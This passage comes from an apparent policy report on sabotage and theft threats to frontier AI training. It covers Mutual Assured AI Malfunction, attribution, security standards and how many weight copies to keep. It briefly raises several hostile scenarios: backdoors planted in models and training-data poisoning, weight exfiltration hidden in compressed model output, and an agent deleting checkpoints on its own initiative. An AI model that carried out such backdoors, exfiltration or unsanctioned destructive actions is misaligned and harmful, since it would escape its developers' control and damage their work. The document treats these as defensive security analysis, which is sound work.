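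An extortionist might make money from an integrity attack by claiming to have planted a backdoor and charging to reveal its trigger. This is speculative, but current detectors can't rule out a backdoor, so even a bluff could force an expensive investigation.

Criminals are therefore a weaker threat than states to the integrity of models, but a serious threat to availability. They are also easier to deter. A backup that makes the ransom not worth paying removes their motive, whereas a state trying to delay a rival benefits from the disruption even if no one pays.

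### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage between states could be useful. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

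Their argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one country had it, that country might develop weapons that left every rival at its mercy. Any country that built it could also lose control of it, which could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a country from building it, whether or not they expect that country to keep control.

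Hendrycks and colleagues then argue that rivals could stop it. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrading a training run, making GPUs fail more often, stealing weights |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupting data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
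| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI |

(Stealing weights is theft, and the victim's project continues. It belongs on the ladder only because a rival with a copy is less far behind.)

Protecting the project completely would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence can protect a surface data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, rivals could recruit insiders, hack the site or sabotage it during construction.

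Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that a government trying to gain a monopoly must expect a rival to disable its project before completion, so no government that understands this should try. They believe this stalemate is already the default, but they want governments to maintain it deliberately and do not intend it to last for decades. They expect most sabotage to stop short of physical attack.

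MAIM depends on several conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to secure each of them:

| Condition | Proposed support |
|---|---|
| Rivals can see progress | Espionage, inspections, and AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules |
| Projects stay vulnerable | Agreements not to fortify data centres, and better cyberattacks |
| Everyone knows the red lines | A clear distinction between dangerous projects and ordinary AI services |
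| Escalation stays under control | An openly discussed ladder, data centres far from cities, and controls that keep chips from reckless governments |

### Whether losing a project is enough to deter

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because nuclear retaliation would destroy a country, while a sabotaged country might lose only an AI project. Barnett and Scher ask whether the consequences would be severe enough to deter anyone.

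Let V be the value a government places on winning a monopoly, C the cost of trying, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and P any further punishment if it does. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − s) × V > C + s × P

If the government values the monopoly at 100 times the cost of the project and faces no further punishment for failing, rivals would need more than a 99% chance of stopping the project to make the attempt unattractive. If failure also brought a punishment as large as the value of the monopoly, a chance of about 50% would be enough. This calculation leaves out the risk of losing control of the AI, which should make the attempt less attractive to a careful government.

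Threats against other assets, the highest step on the ladder, could supply the extra punishment, but they would also make a dispute over AI more likely to become a war. Without such threats, sabotage may still hold back a government that it fails to deter, but rivals would have to keep attacking as the government rebuilt. Barnett and Scher doubt that rivals could do so indefinitely, because the victim learns to defend against each method once it has been used.

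Another weakness of hidden sabotage as a deterrent is that the developer may blame its own design for a degraded training run and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks because they can pass for routine training failures and do little diplomatic damage. They also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. A government could do both by announcing its readiness and concealing individual attacks, but the victims would then have trouble telling whether the threat was real.

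### Seeing a project in time

Barnett and Scher think the stability of MAIM depends heavily on how much rivals can see. They give a condition that can be written as

time to notice + time to act < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond what its rivals would tolerate. If it needs six months, and its rivals take four months to notice and three more to decide and act, they will be a month too late.

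At present, a frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, and a satellite can find a building large enough to hold them. But an image of the building doesn't show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Barnett and Scher also warn that a dangerous advance might need only a small amount of extra training on an existing model. Rivals might then get no warning.

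Countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. This might not work once AI systems can do AI research. Barnett and Scher think countries might then have to delete those systems, and it would be hard to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

### Red lines and escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tolerate everyday AI services and sabotage only destabilising projects. A useful red line must separate the two, and outsiders must be able to tell when someone crosses it. One red line Barnett and Scher suggest is training a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability. That identifies the danger well, but developers can only measure the ability once the model has it, and a rival may find out even later. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to check, but it could permit a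 small dangerous project or forbid a large harmless one.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) are three researchers associated with Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, examines the same problem from a military perspective. It says it is unclear where states' red lines on AI are and how seriously a government would take an attack on its AI infrastructure. The researchers fear that a lead of only several months could give a large enough advantage to provoke strikes.

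They also question whether events would follow an escalation ladder at all, because hostile acts short of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major one, skipping the steps between. For example, a cyberattack meant to slow a training run might also cut power to a military base. The victim may see this as the start of a war even if the attacker regards it as covert sabotage.

Barnett and Scher think the risk of war is high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, but they doubt that leaders would destroy a data centre, given current US–China relations. Both views can be right, because a rival may ignore a threat that leaders don't want to carry out, and those leaders would then have to choose between backing down and escalating. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt, so they are not neutral, but they say they are very uncertain about how stable MAIM would be. They add that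 countries might still rush to build an uncontrollable AI for economic reasons, even if they no longer feared each other's ambitions.

### Sites that have to stay vulnerable

MAIM works only if rivals remain able to disable one another's projects, which security planning aims to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the United States and Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 so that neither side could feel safe enough to attack first. By the same reasoning, a developer that reached RAND's SL5 and could withstand attacks by the most capable states would weaken the deterrent.

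Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and other reckless actors. Barnett and Scher point out that security would then have to be strong enough to stop non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress and sabotage it. On RAND's scale that would be roughly SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates but not leading state-level groups.

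A developer would find it hard to stay at that level. A criminal or terrorist who obtained a state's tools could exploit the same weaknesses as the state. If AI makes skilled hacking cheaper, as Banerjee and Aarne expect, the gap between what states and smaller groups can do will narrow.

Part of the conflict disappears if governments rely on different kinds of vulnerability. Rivals could learn about projects through agreed inspections instead of hacking, and a data centre with excellent computer security would still be exposed to missiles. Developers could then protect their weights and code as well as possible. But rivals would lose the covert and cyber steps, leaving physical attack as their main way to stop a project. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, but a switch that several governments can use gives a saboteur something new to steal or misuse.

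The strikes of 2026 have made it harder to accept leaving data centres deliberately vulnerable. Under MAIM, a rival could see the underground buildings proposed for Stargate UAE as preparation for seeking an AI monopoly, though the UAE has a more ordinary reason to want protection. An agreement not to fortify data centres would also leave them exposed to enemies that are not concerned with the balance of AI power.

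### The case for a declared US policy

A government can also try to deter sabotage of its own AI. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States adopt a strategy for deterring both theft and sabotage by other states. The strategy would include a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a shorter public statement for adversaries. The government might threaten sanctions or diplomatic consequences for stealing weights or attacking AI infrastructure, without saying exactly what it would do in each case.

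The recommendation came from a survey of expert opinion. The researchers interviewed five specialists to draw up an initial list of projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop and rated each project's importance. Seven of them came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven experts estimated how much effort the projects would take. The organisers recruited mainly through professional networks, which they acknowledge may have biased the sample.

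The report's tables rank a national deterrence strategy first for importance, with a score of 46.89. The chapter on the strategy is labeled "Importance #10" in its heading, which is probably a mistake because the scores support first place.

The strategy's first place shows that several experts considered it extremely important, but not that the group agreed it was the top priority. The workshop rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. With at most 14 raters, only one set of ratings produces the strategy's score of 46.89: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. So nine people rated it, and fewer than half of them gave it the top mark. If one of those four had chosen 4 instead, its score would have fallen to 36.89 and its rank to seventh. The strategy was also outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which took account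 of effort and existing work.

Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing, and the report discloses that some of its recommendations could increase Irregular's business. This conflict of interest is more relevant to the recommendations for testing and auditing than to deterrence, which only a government can carry out.

Private ownership complicates such a policy. Companies own most of the leading US models and data centres, and the government has not made clear which attacks on them it would respond to. Gekker and colleagues want the government to define what it will do for companies that face hostile states and what those companies must do in return. Otherwise a company could spend less on security and leave the government to deal with the consequences. Some data centres are also abroad, where the host government would have a say in the response.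 Publicly naming assets as strategic is also risky, because it shows adversaries which ones are valuable and may suggest that they are poorly protected.

A US promise to punish all sabotage would also conflict with MAIM. If the promise worked, China would be less willing to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, and the United States would have less reason to refrain from making one. A government that wanted both policies would have to say which of its own projects a rival could legitimately attack, and it is hard to imagine any government doing so.

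### Proving who did it

To punish sabotage, a government first has to recognise that a failure was deliberate. It then has to identify the attacker and be willing to respond. The expected punishment is roughly

punishment × chance of recognition × chance of identification × chance of a response

If the last three are 50%, 60% and 50%, the attacker should expect only 15% of the threatened punishment. These figures are illustrative, but the result explains why a declared policy would deter open attacks better than covert ones. A drone strike is obviously deliberate, and the attacker may claim responsibility, whereas a model that performs slightly worse than expected may never prompt an investigation. A strong policy might therefore lead some attackers to switch from open attacks to covert ones.

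Gekker and colleagues say that the US government usually traces major cyber operations to their source, often to a specific group. It has more trouble producing evidence that convinces the public, partly because it wants to keep its intelligence sources secret. An accused government can deny responsibility and call any retaliation unprovoked. Gekker and colleagues want the strategy to settle in advance how the United States will act when an adversary disputes its findings.

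AI may make attackers harder to identify. Generous and colleagues contrast cyberattacks with nuclear attacks, which satellites and forensic tests can trace. They suggest that AI could help attackers design weapons that are difficult to trace, or spread disinformation that points to someone else, but they cite no case of either. Defenders can also use AI to examine logs and malicious code, so the overall effect is uncertain.

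### When each side degrades the other

If deterrence fails, the result may be a slow contest rather than one decisive attack. Clancy and Naugle describe a contest in which each country tries to build up its own AI while reducing what its rival can build. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technologies.

The model is a diagram of causes and effects. AI needs accelerators, electricity, water, datasets and skilled workers. As a country builds more AI, one of these becomes scarce, the government or industry invests in more of it, and the new supply arrives after a delay. Growth stalls if the shortage lasts. A country with plenty of chips, for example, can't use them all until it has enough power and cooling.

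A rival can worsen the shortages through physical attacks, cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy. The country may respond in kind, since the same model applies to both sides. The model helps identify likely targets. If electricity limits a country's AI, destroying a power station will do more harm than destroying chips that would have sat idle for lack of power. Inputs that take longest to replace are also attractive targets, which fits the concern about scarce electrical transformers.

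Clancy and Naugle propose measuring sovereignty as the share of a country's AI computing that it controls itself. Sabotage can make this measure misleading. Suppose a country has 60 units of computing at home and uses 40 abroad, so its sovereignty is 60%. If an enemy destroys 20 of the foreign units, sovereignty rises to 75% even though the country has lost a fifth of its computing. Clancy and Naugle measure total AI power separately, and an analyst would need both figures.

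The model doesn't quantify how strongly one factor affects another, so it can't predict how much damage an attack would do or who would win. It leaves out data poisoning, tampering with the supply of accelerators, and the effect of AI security, and so misses much of the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about attacks on power, water and buildings than for attacks on a training run.

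It also does more to explain why rivals might attack each other than why they might stop, and it doesn't show which of two outcomes is more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to produce a standoff, whereas in Clancy and Naugle's model, rivals could damage each other for years.

### Does 2026 make sabotage more likely?

States have arguably had little reason to sabotage AI. Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics that such attacks are unlikely at current AI capabilities. They note that earlier state sabotage targeted military technology, such as nuclear programmes, or critical infrastructure. They judged that AI was not yet essential to developing weapons, and that the United States and China were not urgently racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). They expect sabotage to become plausible if either changes.

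The strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia show that states at war will attack data centres, which weakens any argument that governments would regard them as off limits. AI also seems to be getting more closely tied to military power. Clancy and Naugle describe strategic rivals as racing to build AI agents into their armed forces, which would give an enemy a more conventional reason to attack the computers that run those agents.

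But the strikes are poor evidence about peacetime, since the attackers were already at war. They don't confirm MAIM either, because neither Iran's strikes nor those between Russia and Ukraine were a response to a bid for AI dominance.

There is even less public evidence of covert sabotage by states, and no confirmed case of a government degrading a frontier training run. This is only weak evidence that none has tried, since a competent attempt would be hard to recognise. The sceptical argument also applies only to states. Insiders with grievances and extortionists have motives that don't depend on an arms race, so developers have reason to prepare for both whatever happens between the United States and China.

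## What security standards cover and leave out

A company preparing for sabotage will usually start from a published security standard, which customers and governments can also use to check the company. The main documents on AI data centres so far cover theft and some kinds of tampering in detail, but contain much less on keeping a site running during an attack.

### The SL5 Standard

The most demanding of these documents is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a group of security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of reaching SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, describes RAND's scale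 in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* as a blueprint for protecting model weights from theft and misuse.

Thiergart and colleagues take on a broader task. They plan for attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They expect states to want AI that can automate AI research, or to want to stop a rival from getting it, and the second aim is a reason for sabotage. Their objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the assets they want to protect include training data, because an attacker could poison it.

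Much of the draft would make tampering harder. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated networks limited to systems that need direct access to the weights. No code runs there until the developer has tested and signed it, and engineers can't write or edit programs inside. Accelerators must reject unsigned firmware even if the installer controls the server. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must come from the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers. Nobody may be alone in the rooms that house the network.

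These rules would have blocked the easiest forms of the attacks described earlier. An engineer with a grievance could not secretly edit a training job in an enclave, and a package advertised as speeding up training would have to pass testing first. The rules are looser in the network outside the enclaves, where AI models may run experiments on code that people haven't fully reviewed. The draft confines those experiments so they can't reach the weights. But if someone corrupted the results, researchers might choose a worse design for the next large model and then train it in the enclave.

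Outside data has to wait in a separate staging area until automated detectors have screened it, and people review what the detectors flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They therefore want developers to record which detector version screened each piece of data, so that it can be rescreened when detectors improve. That would help a developer find poisoned data that earlier screening missed, but not identify which checkpoints were trained on it.

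### Where the SL5 Standard is thin

The draft's rules for buildings come from ICD 705, a US intelligence directive on rooms where people handle secrets. They require unbroken walls, soundproofing, shielding against stray radio signals, and alarms that guards answer within 5 or 15 minutes. Even the power conditioning rule is meant to stop spies from reading information off the power line. A locked and guarded room will also keep out some saboteurs, but soundproofing doesn't protect against the loss of the grid connection.

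Developers don't have to apply all of ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues say the right subset depends on whether a developer is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and other threats, but they don't list which rules apply in each case. A developer could therefore leave sabotage out of its threat model and still claim to have followed the draft's rules for buildings.

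The draft is an "overlay", a set of additions to an existing standard, in this case SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It adds guidance on about 40 controls from ten of the catalogue's 20 families. Those ten don't include contingency planning, which covers backups, alternative sites and recovery. None of the 40 or so controls requires emergency power either.

Thiergart and colleagues may still consider backups necessary, since they expect developers to meet most of the existing high-security baselines too, and they limited version 0.1 to measures that take years to arrange. But a second site takes years to build and some electrical equipment takes years to arrive, so by the draft's own test, those measures belonged in the first version. The existing baselines were also not written for synchronous training runs or for attackers who can spend $1 billion.

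Some of the new controls could cause outages. Traffic between sites has to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The link fails if either device does, so if each is out of action 0.1% of the time, the link will be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single device. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these devices as an open question. They also suggest that accelerators might erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. This would make theft harder, but a saboteur could trigger the erasure on purpose.

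### NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers sabotage more fully in its list of 14 threats and challenges. Several involve disruption or tampering, including denial of service, altered firmware and sabotage by insiders. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that when a training run is spread over several data centres, an attacker could interfere with the long-distance links between them.

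Their recommendations are less balanced. They want operators to log requests at the gateway mainly to catch distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. They justify closer monitoring mostly by the risk that data and models will leak. They recommend "zero trust", which means continuously checking every user and device, to keep attackers from reaching or stealing the model. These measures would also help against a saboteur who needs to log in, and the recommended hardware checks would help against altered firmware.

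Guo and Tomlinson's recommendation most relevant to disruption is fault-tolerant training, which they intend for hardware failures and software "glitches". They describe one technique, dynamic replay, in which the remaining machines recompute only the work lost when a machine fails partway through a training step, so the job doesn't have to go back to a checkpoint. This should work just as well if someone crashed the machine deliberately. It wouldn't help if someone altered the training program, and an attack on the power supply might not leave enough machines running for it to work.

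Work has started on some of the areas that Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves out, such as power and cooling controls. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision of an older guide, now covers building automation and is open for comment until 30 November. It also serves railways and waterworks, so it can't be expected to cover the specific needs of a training cluster. A July workshop agenda published by NIST (2026) lists talks on a security framework for AI data centres from the agency's own AI centre and on an SL3 standard from RAND. If RAND's standard follows its 2024 report, it too will be mainly about theft.

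The comment period on Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it could become binding on many of them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became conditions of federal contracts. The wording on fault tolerance therefore matters, because a contractor that had to plan only for glitches could test its recovery by unplugging one server and never test whether it could recover after an intruder deleted the checkpoints.

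### No agreed names for sabotage

FAI compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. The standards included SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard), and SOC 2, which auditors use to assess service companies. It found that the industry lacks a common vocabulary for AI security events, such as manipulation of checkpoints or sabotage of a training run.

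The same gap exists for theft of model weights, but it probably does more harm in the case of sabotage, which is harder to recognize than theft. If the same intruder corrupts checkpoints at two companies, one may record a storage fault and the other a software bug. Neither would think to warn the other, and anyone counting incidents across the industry would miss the pattern.

FAI recommends an agreed list of AI incidents, including poisoned checkpoints and tampered training data, with a response plan for each. It also advises operators to plan for slow recoveries and for intruders who stay hidden for a long time. Until there is a dedicated standard, it recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as one of their most sensitive systems.

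FAI's analysis and NIST's draft agree on many points, but they aren't independent. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting AI infrastructure, credits the FAI analysis to Bennett Tomlinson, whose name is also on the NIST draft.

US agencies have since defined one kind of AI incident in a way that excludes sabotage. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices apply when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The agencies count an agent's actions as instructed if an attacker directed them, for example through a planted backdoor.

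If an agent deletes a run's checkpoints on its own initiative, that is a control incident, while a deletion caused by a backdoor falls under the older rules for cyberattacks. The distinction is reasonable, because the first case calls for a better-behaved agent and the second for a search for the intruder. But the operator sees the same missing checkpoints in both cases and may need weeks to find the cause, so the first few hours of the response should be the same.

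NIST also plans to fill some of the remaining gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will update its main guide to incident response and is considering adding a section on cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Related guidance would cover training data, models, the infrastructure they run on and the supply chain. NIST may also revise its advice on logs to cover where data came from and what evidence investigators need, which would be especially useful for recognising sabotage.

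### Defence law and overall coverage

According to the American Security Project, section 1543 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 gives the Department of Defense until December 2026 to study how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The study could influence how the government responds to an attack on a private data centre that hosts military work. As described, the study doesn't cover how companies should build or defend such a data centre.

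The table compares the documents. "Tampering" means damage to integrity, and "disruption" means damage to availability.

| Document | Status | Theft | Tampering | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard 0.1, by Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | Detailed rules | Detailed rules for code, chips and staff; screening of data unsolved | A stated aim, but no added rules on backups or emergency power |
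| SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | Initial draft, July 2026; voluntary for companies | Main concern of several recommendations | Several threats listed; mostly general remedies | Denial of service listed; fault tolerance aimed at accidents; power and cooling left out |
| Guide to operational technology, from NIST | Draft, September 2026 | Not its main subject | Control systems in general | Control systems in general |
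| Gap analysis, by FAI | Think-tank study, February 2026 | Finds gaps | Finds gaps, including checkpoints | Advises planning for long recoveries |
| Incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Published October 2026; voluntary | Only if an agent acts uninstructed | Only if an agent acts uninstructed | Only if an agent acts uninstructed |
| Defence act, section 1543 | Law; study due December 2026 | Deterring cyberattacks in general | Deterring cyberattacks in general | Deterring cyberattacks in general |

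### Do markets already protect availability?

Thin coverage of disruption would matter less if the fear of lost revenue already made companies protect availability, as Banerjee and Aarne argue.

This argument is convincing for everyday faults. Suppose a $2 billion site earns $1 billion a year, and such faults stop it 0.5% of the time. The owner loses $5 million a year, and can see that loss in its accounts and compare it with the price of better generators.

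If there is also a 1% chance each year that a state will attack the site and close it for six months, the average loss, counting only revenue, is again $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. But in most years the owner loses nothing, so the risk is easy to ignore. Even an owner who took it seriously would not build a second $2 billion site to avoid an expected loss of $25 million.

The owner's loss may also be only part of the total. If the hospitals, government departments and businesses that depend on the site would together lose nine times as much as the owner, the total expected loss is $250 million. A measure that removed the risk for $100 million would then be worth buying, but the owner would refuse to pay for it, which is a market failure. If the measure cost $1 billion, it would not be worth buying even for the government. The figures are invented, but they suggest that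 policy should concentrate on measures of intermediate cost, such as spare transformers or reserved capacity elsewhere. The American Security Project notes that a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates everything, including the AI hardware, and few sites could justify that.

Revenue is also a weaker guide to how much protection is worth for clusters that don't serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company. A company doing such research has strong reason to avoid delay, especially in a close race, but it can't use lost sales to estimate what protection is worth.

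Companies also can't count on renting replacement capacity after an attack. The American Security Project estimates that about 1% of data-centre capacity is available. A company that kept a large cluster idle for emergencies would bear a cost that its competitors avoid.

In 2026, AWS lost customers' data in the Gulf even though it had strong commercial reasons to stay online and had built spare zones. MiroHost, in a country already under attack, had reserved capacity abroad before a strike destroyed its site that year. Companies evidently pay for protection against states when they think an attack is likely, but some of that protection takes years to build. The US government doesn't rely on the market to protect its own systems. FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud services, requires providers of high-impact services to keep enough redundancy to meet set recovery goals.

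### Making AI data centres critical infrastructure

The American Security Project wants to extend federal protection by making AI data centres the seventeenth US critical infrastructure sector. A 2024 presidential memorandum recognises 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and assigns each to a federal agency. Data centres have no sector of their own, so different agencies are responsible for different parts of them.

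Under the proposal, CISA would lead the new sector and work with NIST on minimum security standards. Designated sites would have to report serious cyber incidents. CISA would also coordinate with the agencies for water, energy and communications, map how data centres depend on those services, and run joint exercises. President Trump could make the change by amending the memorandum.

The strongest case for designation concerns disruption. A data centre's owner can't secure the local water utility, and a water regulator has little reason to think about training runs. The American Security Project found no federal body responsible for the connection between data centres and water utilities. It also says that operators rarely report intrusions because they aren't required to, so the frequency of attacks is unknown.

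Designating a sector as critical infrastructure can achieve little by itself. Water and energy have long been designated, yet the American Security Project describes a Chinese group that spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility supplying both electricity and water, and Iranian hackers who forced a Pennsylvania water system into manual operation. It adds that many of the water systems serving data centres have few IT staff and outdated controls. Designation doesn't fund better controls, and CISA would need more money and people to take on another sector.

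New rules could also make the problem worse. The American Security Project itself blames overlapping regulation for slowing construction and concentrating the market, which creates single points of failure. If a federal baseline were added to existing rules, large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and the market might become even more concentrated. To avoid this, the baseline would have to replace some current rules.

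Choosing which sites to designate is also difficult. The proposal would designate only the largest facilities, which limits the burden, but size is a poor guide to how much harm an attack could do. A small building that stores the only clean checkpoints may matter more than a huge one running chatbots. A public list of designated sites would also help attackers find targets.

The cost of protection is also uncertain. The American Security Project calls for at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion for computing. The source it cites for the $2 billion is a general guide to data centre costs. An investor estimated that protecting a Russian data centre takes 5 to 10% of the site's cost. At that rate, protecting $500 billion of construction would cost $25 billion to $50 billion, though the rate may be too high for American sites,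 few of which need drone nets.

Congress could require large AI data centres to report attacks without creating a sector, which would provide one of the main benefits of having one. It would first have to define what they must report, which raises the problem of vocabulary again.

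## Planning against theft and disruption together

None of the published standards covers how to balance the risk of theft against the risk of disruption, so developers have to work that out themselves. Many security controls reduce both risks, but some reduce only one, and a few reduce one while increasing the other.

| Effect | Controls |
|---|---|
| Help against theft and disruption | Least access, two-person approval, staff vetting, verified firmware, tamper-evident logs |
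| Help against theft only | Limits on outgoing data, shielding against stray radio signals |
| Help against disruption only | Spare transformers, extra generators, fault-tolerant training |
| Help against one and hurt the other | Number of copies, network isolation, number of sites, secrecy about incidents |

### Controls that serve both aims

Least access means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. Planners concerned only with theft might control who can read the weights more tightly than who can change them. To guard against disruption as well, they have to treat reading, changing and deleting as separate permissions. A backup program, for example, needs permission to add new files but not to delete old ones.

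Write-once storage enforces that rule because nobody can alter a saved file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, and it would be just as useful for checkpoints and logs. In a tamper-evident log, each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so deleting or editing an entry creates a detectable mismatch. Investigators can then trust the log when they need to find out who copied the weights or changed the training code.

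Two-person approval makes it harder for one insider to steal or damage anything, but it can also delay urgent repairs. If a repair needs approval from two named people and each is available 90% of the time, both will be available only 81% of the time. Letting any two of five qualified people approve it raises the figure to 99.95%, but also raises the number of pairs who could conspire from one to ten.

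Vetting and compartmentalisation (limiting what each employee knows) also have drawbacks. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, warned that US security clearances are too slow for AI companies and that extreme compartmentalisation would make their staff far less productive. Banerjee and Aarne add that if only a few researchers understand how a company filters its training data, they gain a lot of power.

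Thiergart also argued for much simpler systems, because every additional part is another place to attack. Removing unused software should help against both thieves and saboteurs. Removing spare equipment would also simplify a site, but would slow its recovery.

### Controls that serve one aim

Limits on outgoing data work only against theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published in 2026, considers an intruder who has taken over a model server and must smuggle the weights out over the network by hiding them in the model's normal output. The limits have to account for compression. If the thief in the earlier example could shrink the two terabytes of weights to a tenth of their size, copying them would take 10 days instead of 100.

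A spare electrical transformer shortens a power outage but does not prevent theft. Recomputing a sample of training steps can reveal tampering but not copying.

A developer that counts all these measures together as "security" can easily overlook a gap. If it spent $50 million on output limits, shielded rooms and encryption but nothing on spare equipment, the total would look impressive, but a fire could still stop its work for months. Recording whether each control protects against theft, disruption or both would make the gap obvious.

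### Controls that pull in opposite directions

Isolating a network slows down both thieves and the owner's repairs, and output limits can do the same. If a fire destroys one site, a surviving site with the same daily limit would need 100 days to send the full weights to a replacement.

The developer could avoid that delay by sending encrypted copies to other sites in advance, over a separate link that connects only to those sites and carries only encrypted files. The link would need close monitoring, because an intruder who controlled the encryption machine could use the link to get around the limit.

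Choosing between one fortified site and several ordinary ones is harder. The American Security Project describes spreading important systems over data centres hundreds of miles apart so they can survive a regional disaster. But if each site has a usable copy of the weights, a thief can target the least protected site. Nevo's list of attack routes, taken from RAND, includes extra copies with weaker protection. One compromise is to use the weights at a single heavily protected site and keep only encrypted copies elsewhere. The encrypted copies protect against losing the weights, but they don't replace the main site's computing power.

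Secrecy about incidents has a similar drawback. A company that reports an attack helps others recognise it, but the report may also reveal the company's defences or alert the attacker. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance, after a national deterrence strategy. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can exchange such information.

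Legal uncertainty may also discourage reporting. The American Security Project says that a 2015 law protecting companies from liability for sharing threat information with the government lapsed in September 2025. As of June 2026, a temporary extension was due to expire on 30 September. With or without this protection, companies can reduce the risk of reporting by sharing details of the malicious software but not the layout of their networks.

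### How many copies to keep

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, described the conflict over how many copies to keep of a key for encrypted data. Keeping the key in one well-guarded place is most secure, but Shamir notes that a single misfortune, such as sabotage, can then make it inaccessible. Keeping several copies reduces that danger but gives thieves more places to look.

The same conflict applies to weights. Suppose that each year a site has a 1% chance of theft and a 5% chance of destruction, independently of other sites. If only one site holds a full copy, the weights have a 1% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost that year.

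With three full copies, a thief needs to succeed at only one site:

chance of theft = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

The developer loses the weights only if all three sites are destroyed:

chance of loss = 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

A developer can improve on both by encrypting the weights and splitting the key. Each site keeps the full encrypted weights and one share of the key, and any two shares are enough to restore the key. A thief who robs one site gets an encrypted file and a share that is useless by itself. To read the weights, the thief has to rob at least two:

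chance of theft = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The developer loses the weights if at least two sites are destroyed:

chance of loss = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The last column of the table adds a 1% chance that a single attack destroys every site.

| Arrangement | Theft | Loss | Loss including the joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Three full copies | 3% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
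| Split key, all three shares needed | 0.0001% | 14% | 15% |
| Split key, any two of three shares needed | 0.03% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Split key, any three of five shares needed | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

*On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) compares keeping full copies of a secret with splitting it into shares that are all needed to recover it. Full copies protect well against destruction but badly against theft, and splitting does the reverse. Requiring only some of the shares gives reasonable protection against both.

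The joint attack keeps the chance of loss at about 1% or higher in every arrangement, so the sites should be located where a single attacker is unlikely to reach them all. This separation matters even more with a split key than with full copies, because if an attack destroys two of three sites, a full copy at the third is enough to recover but a single share is not.

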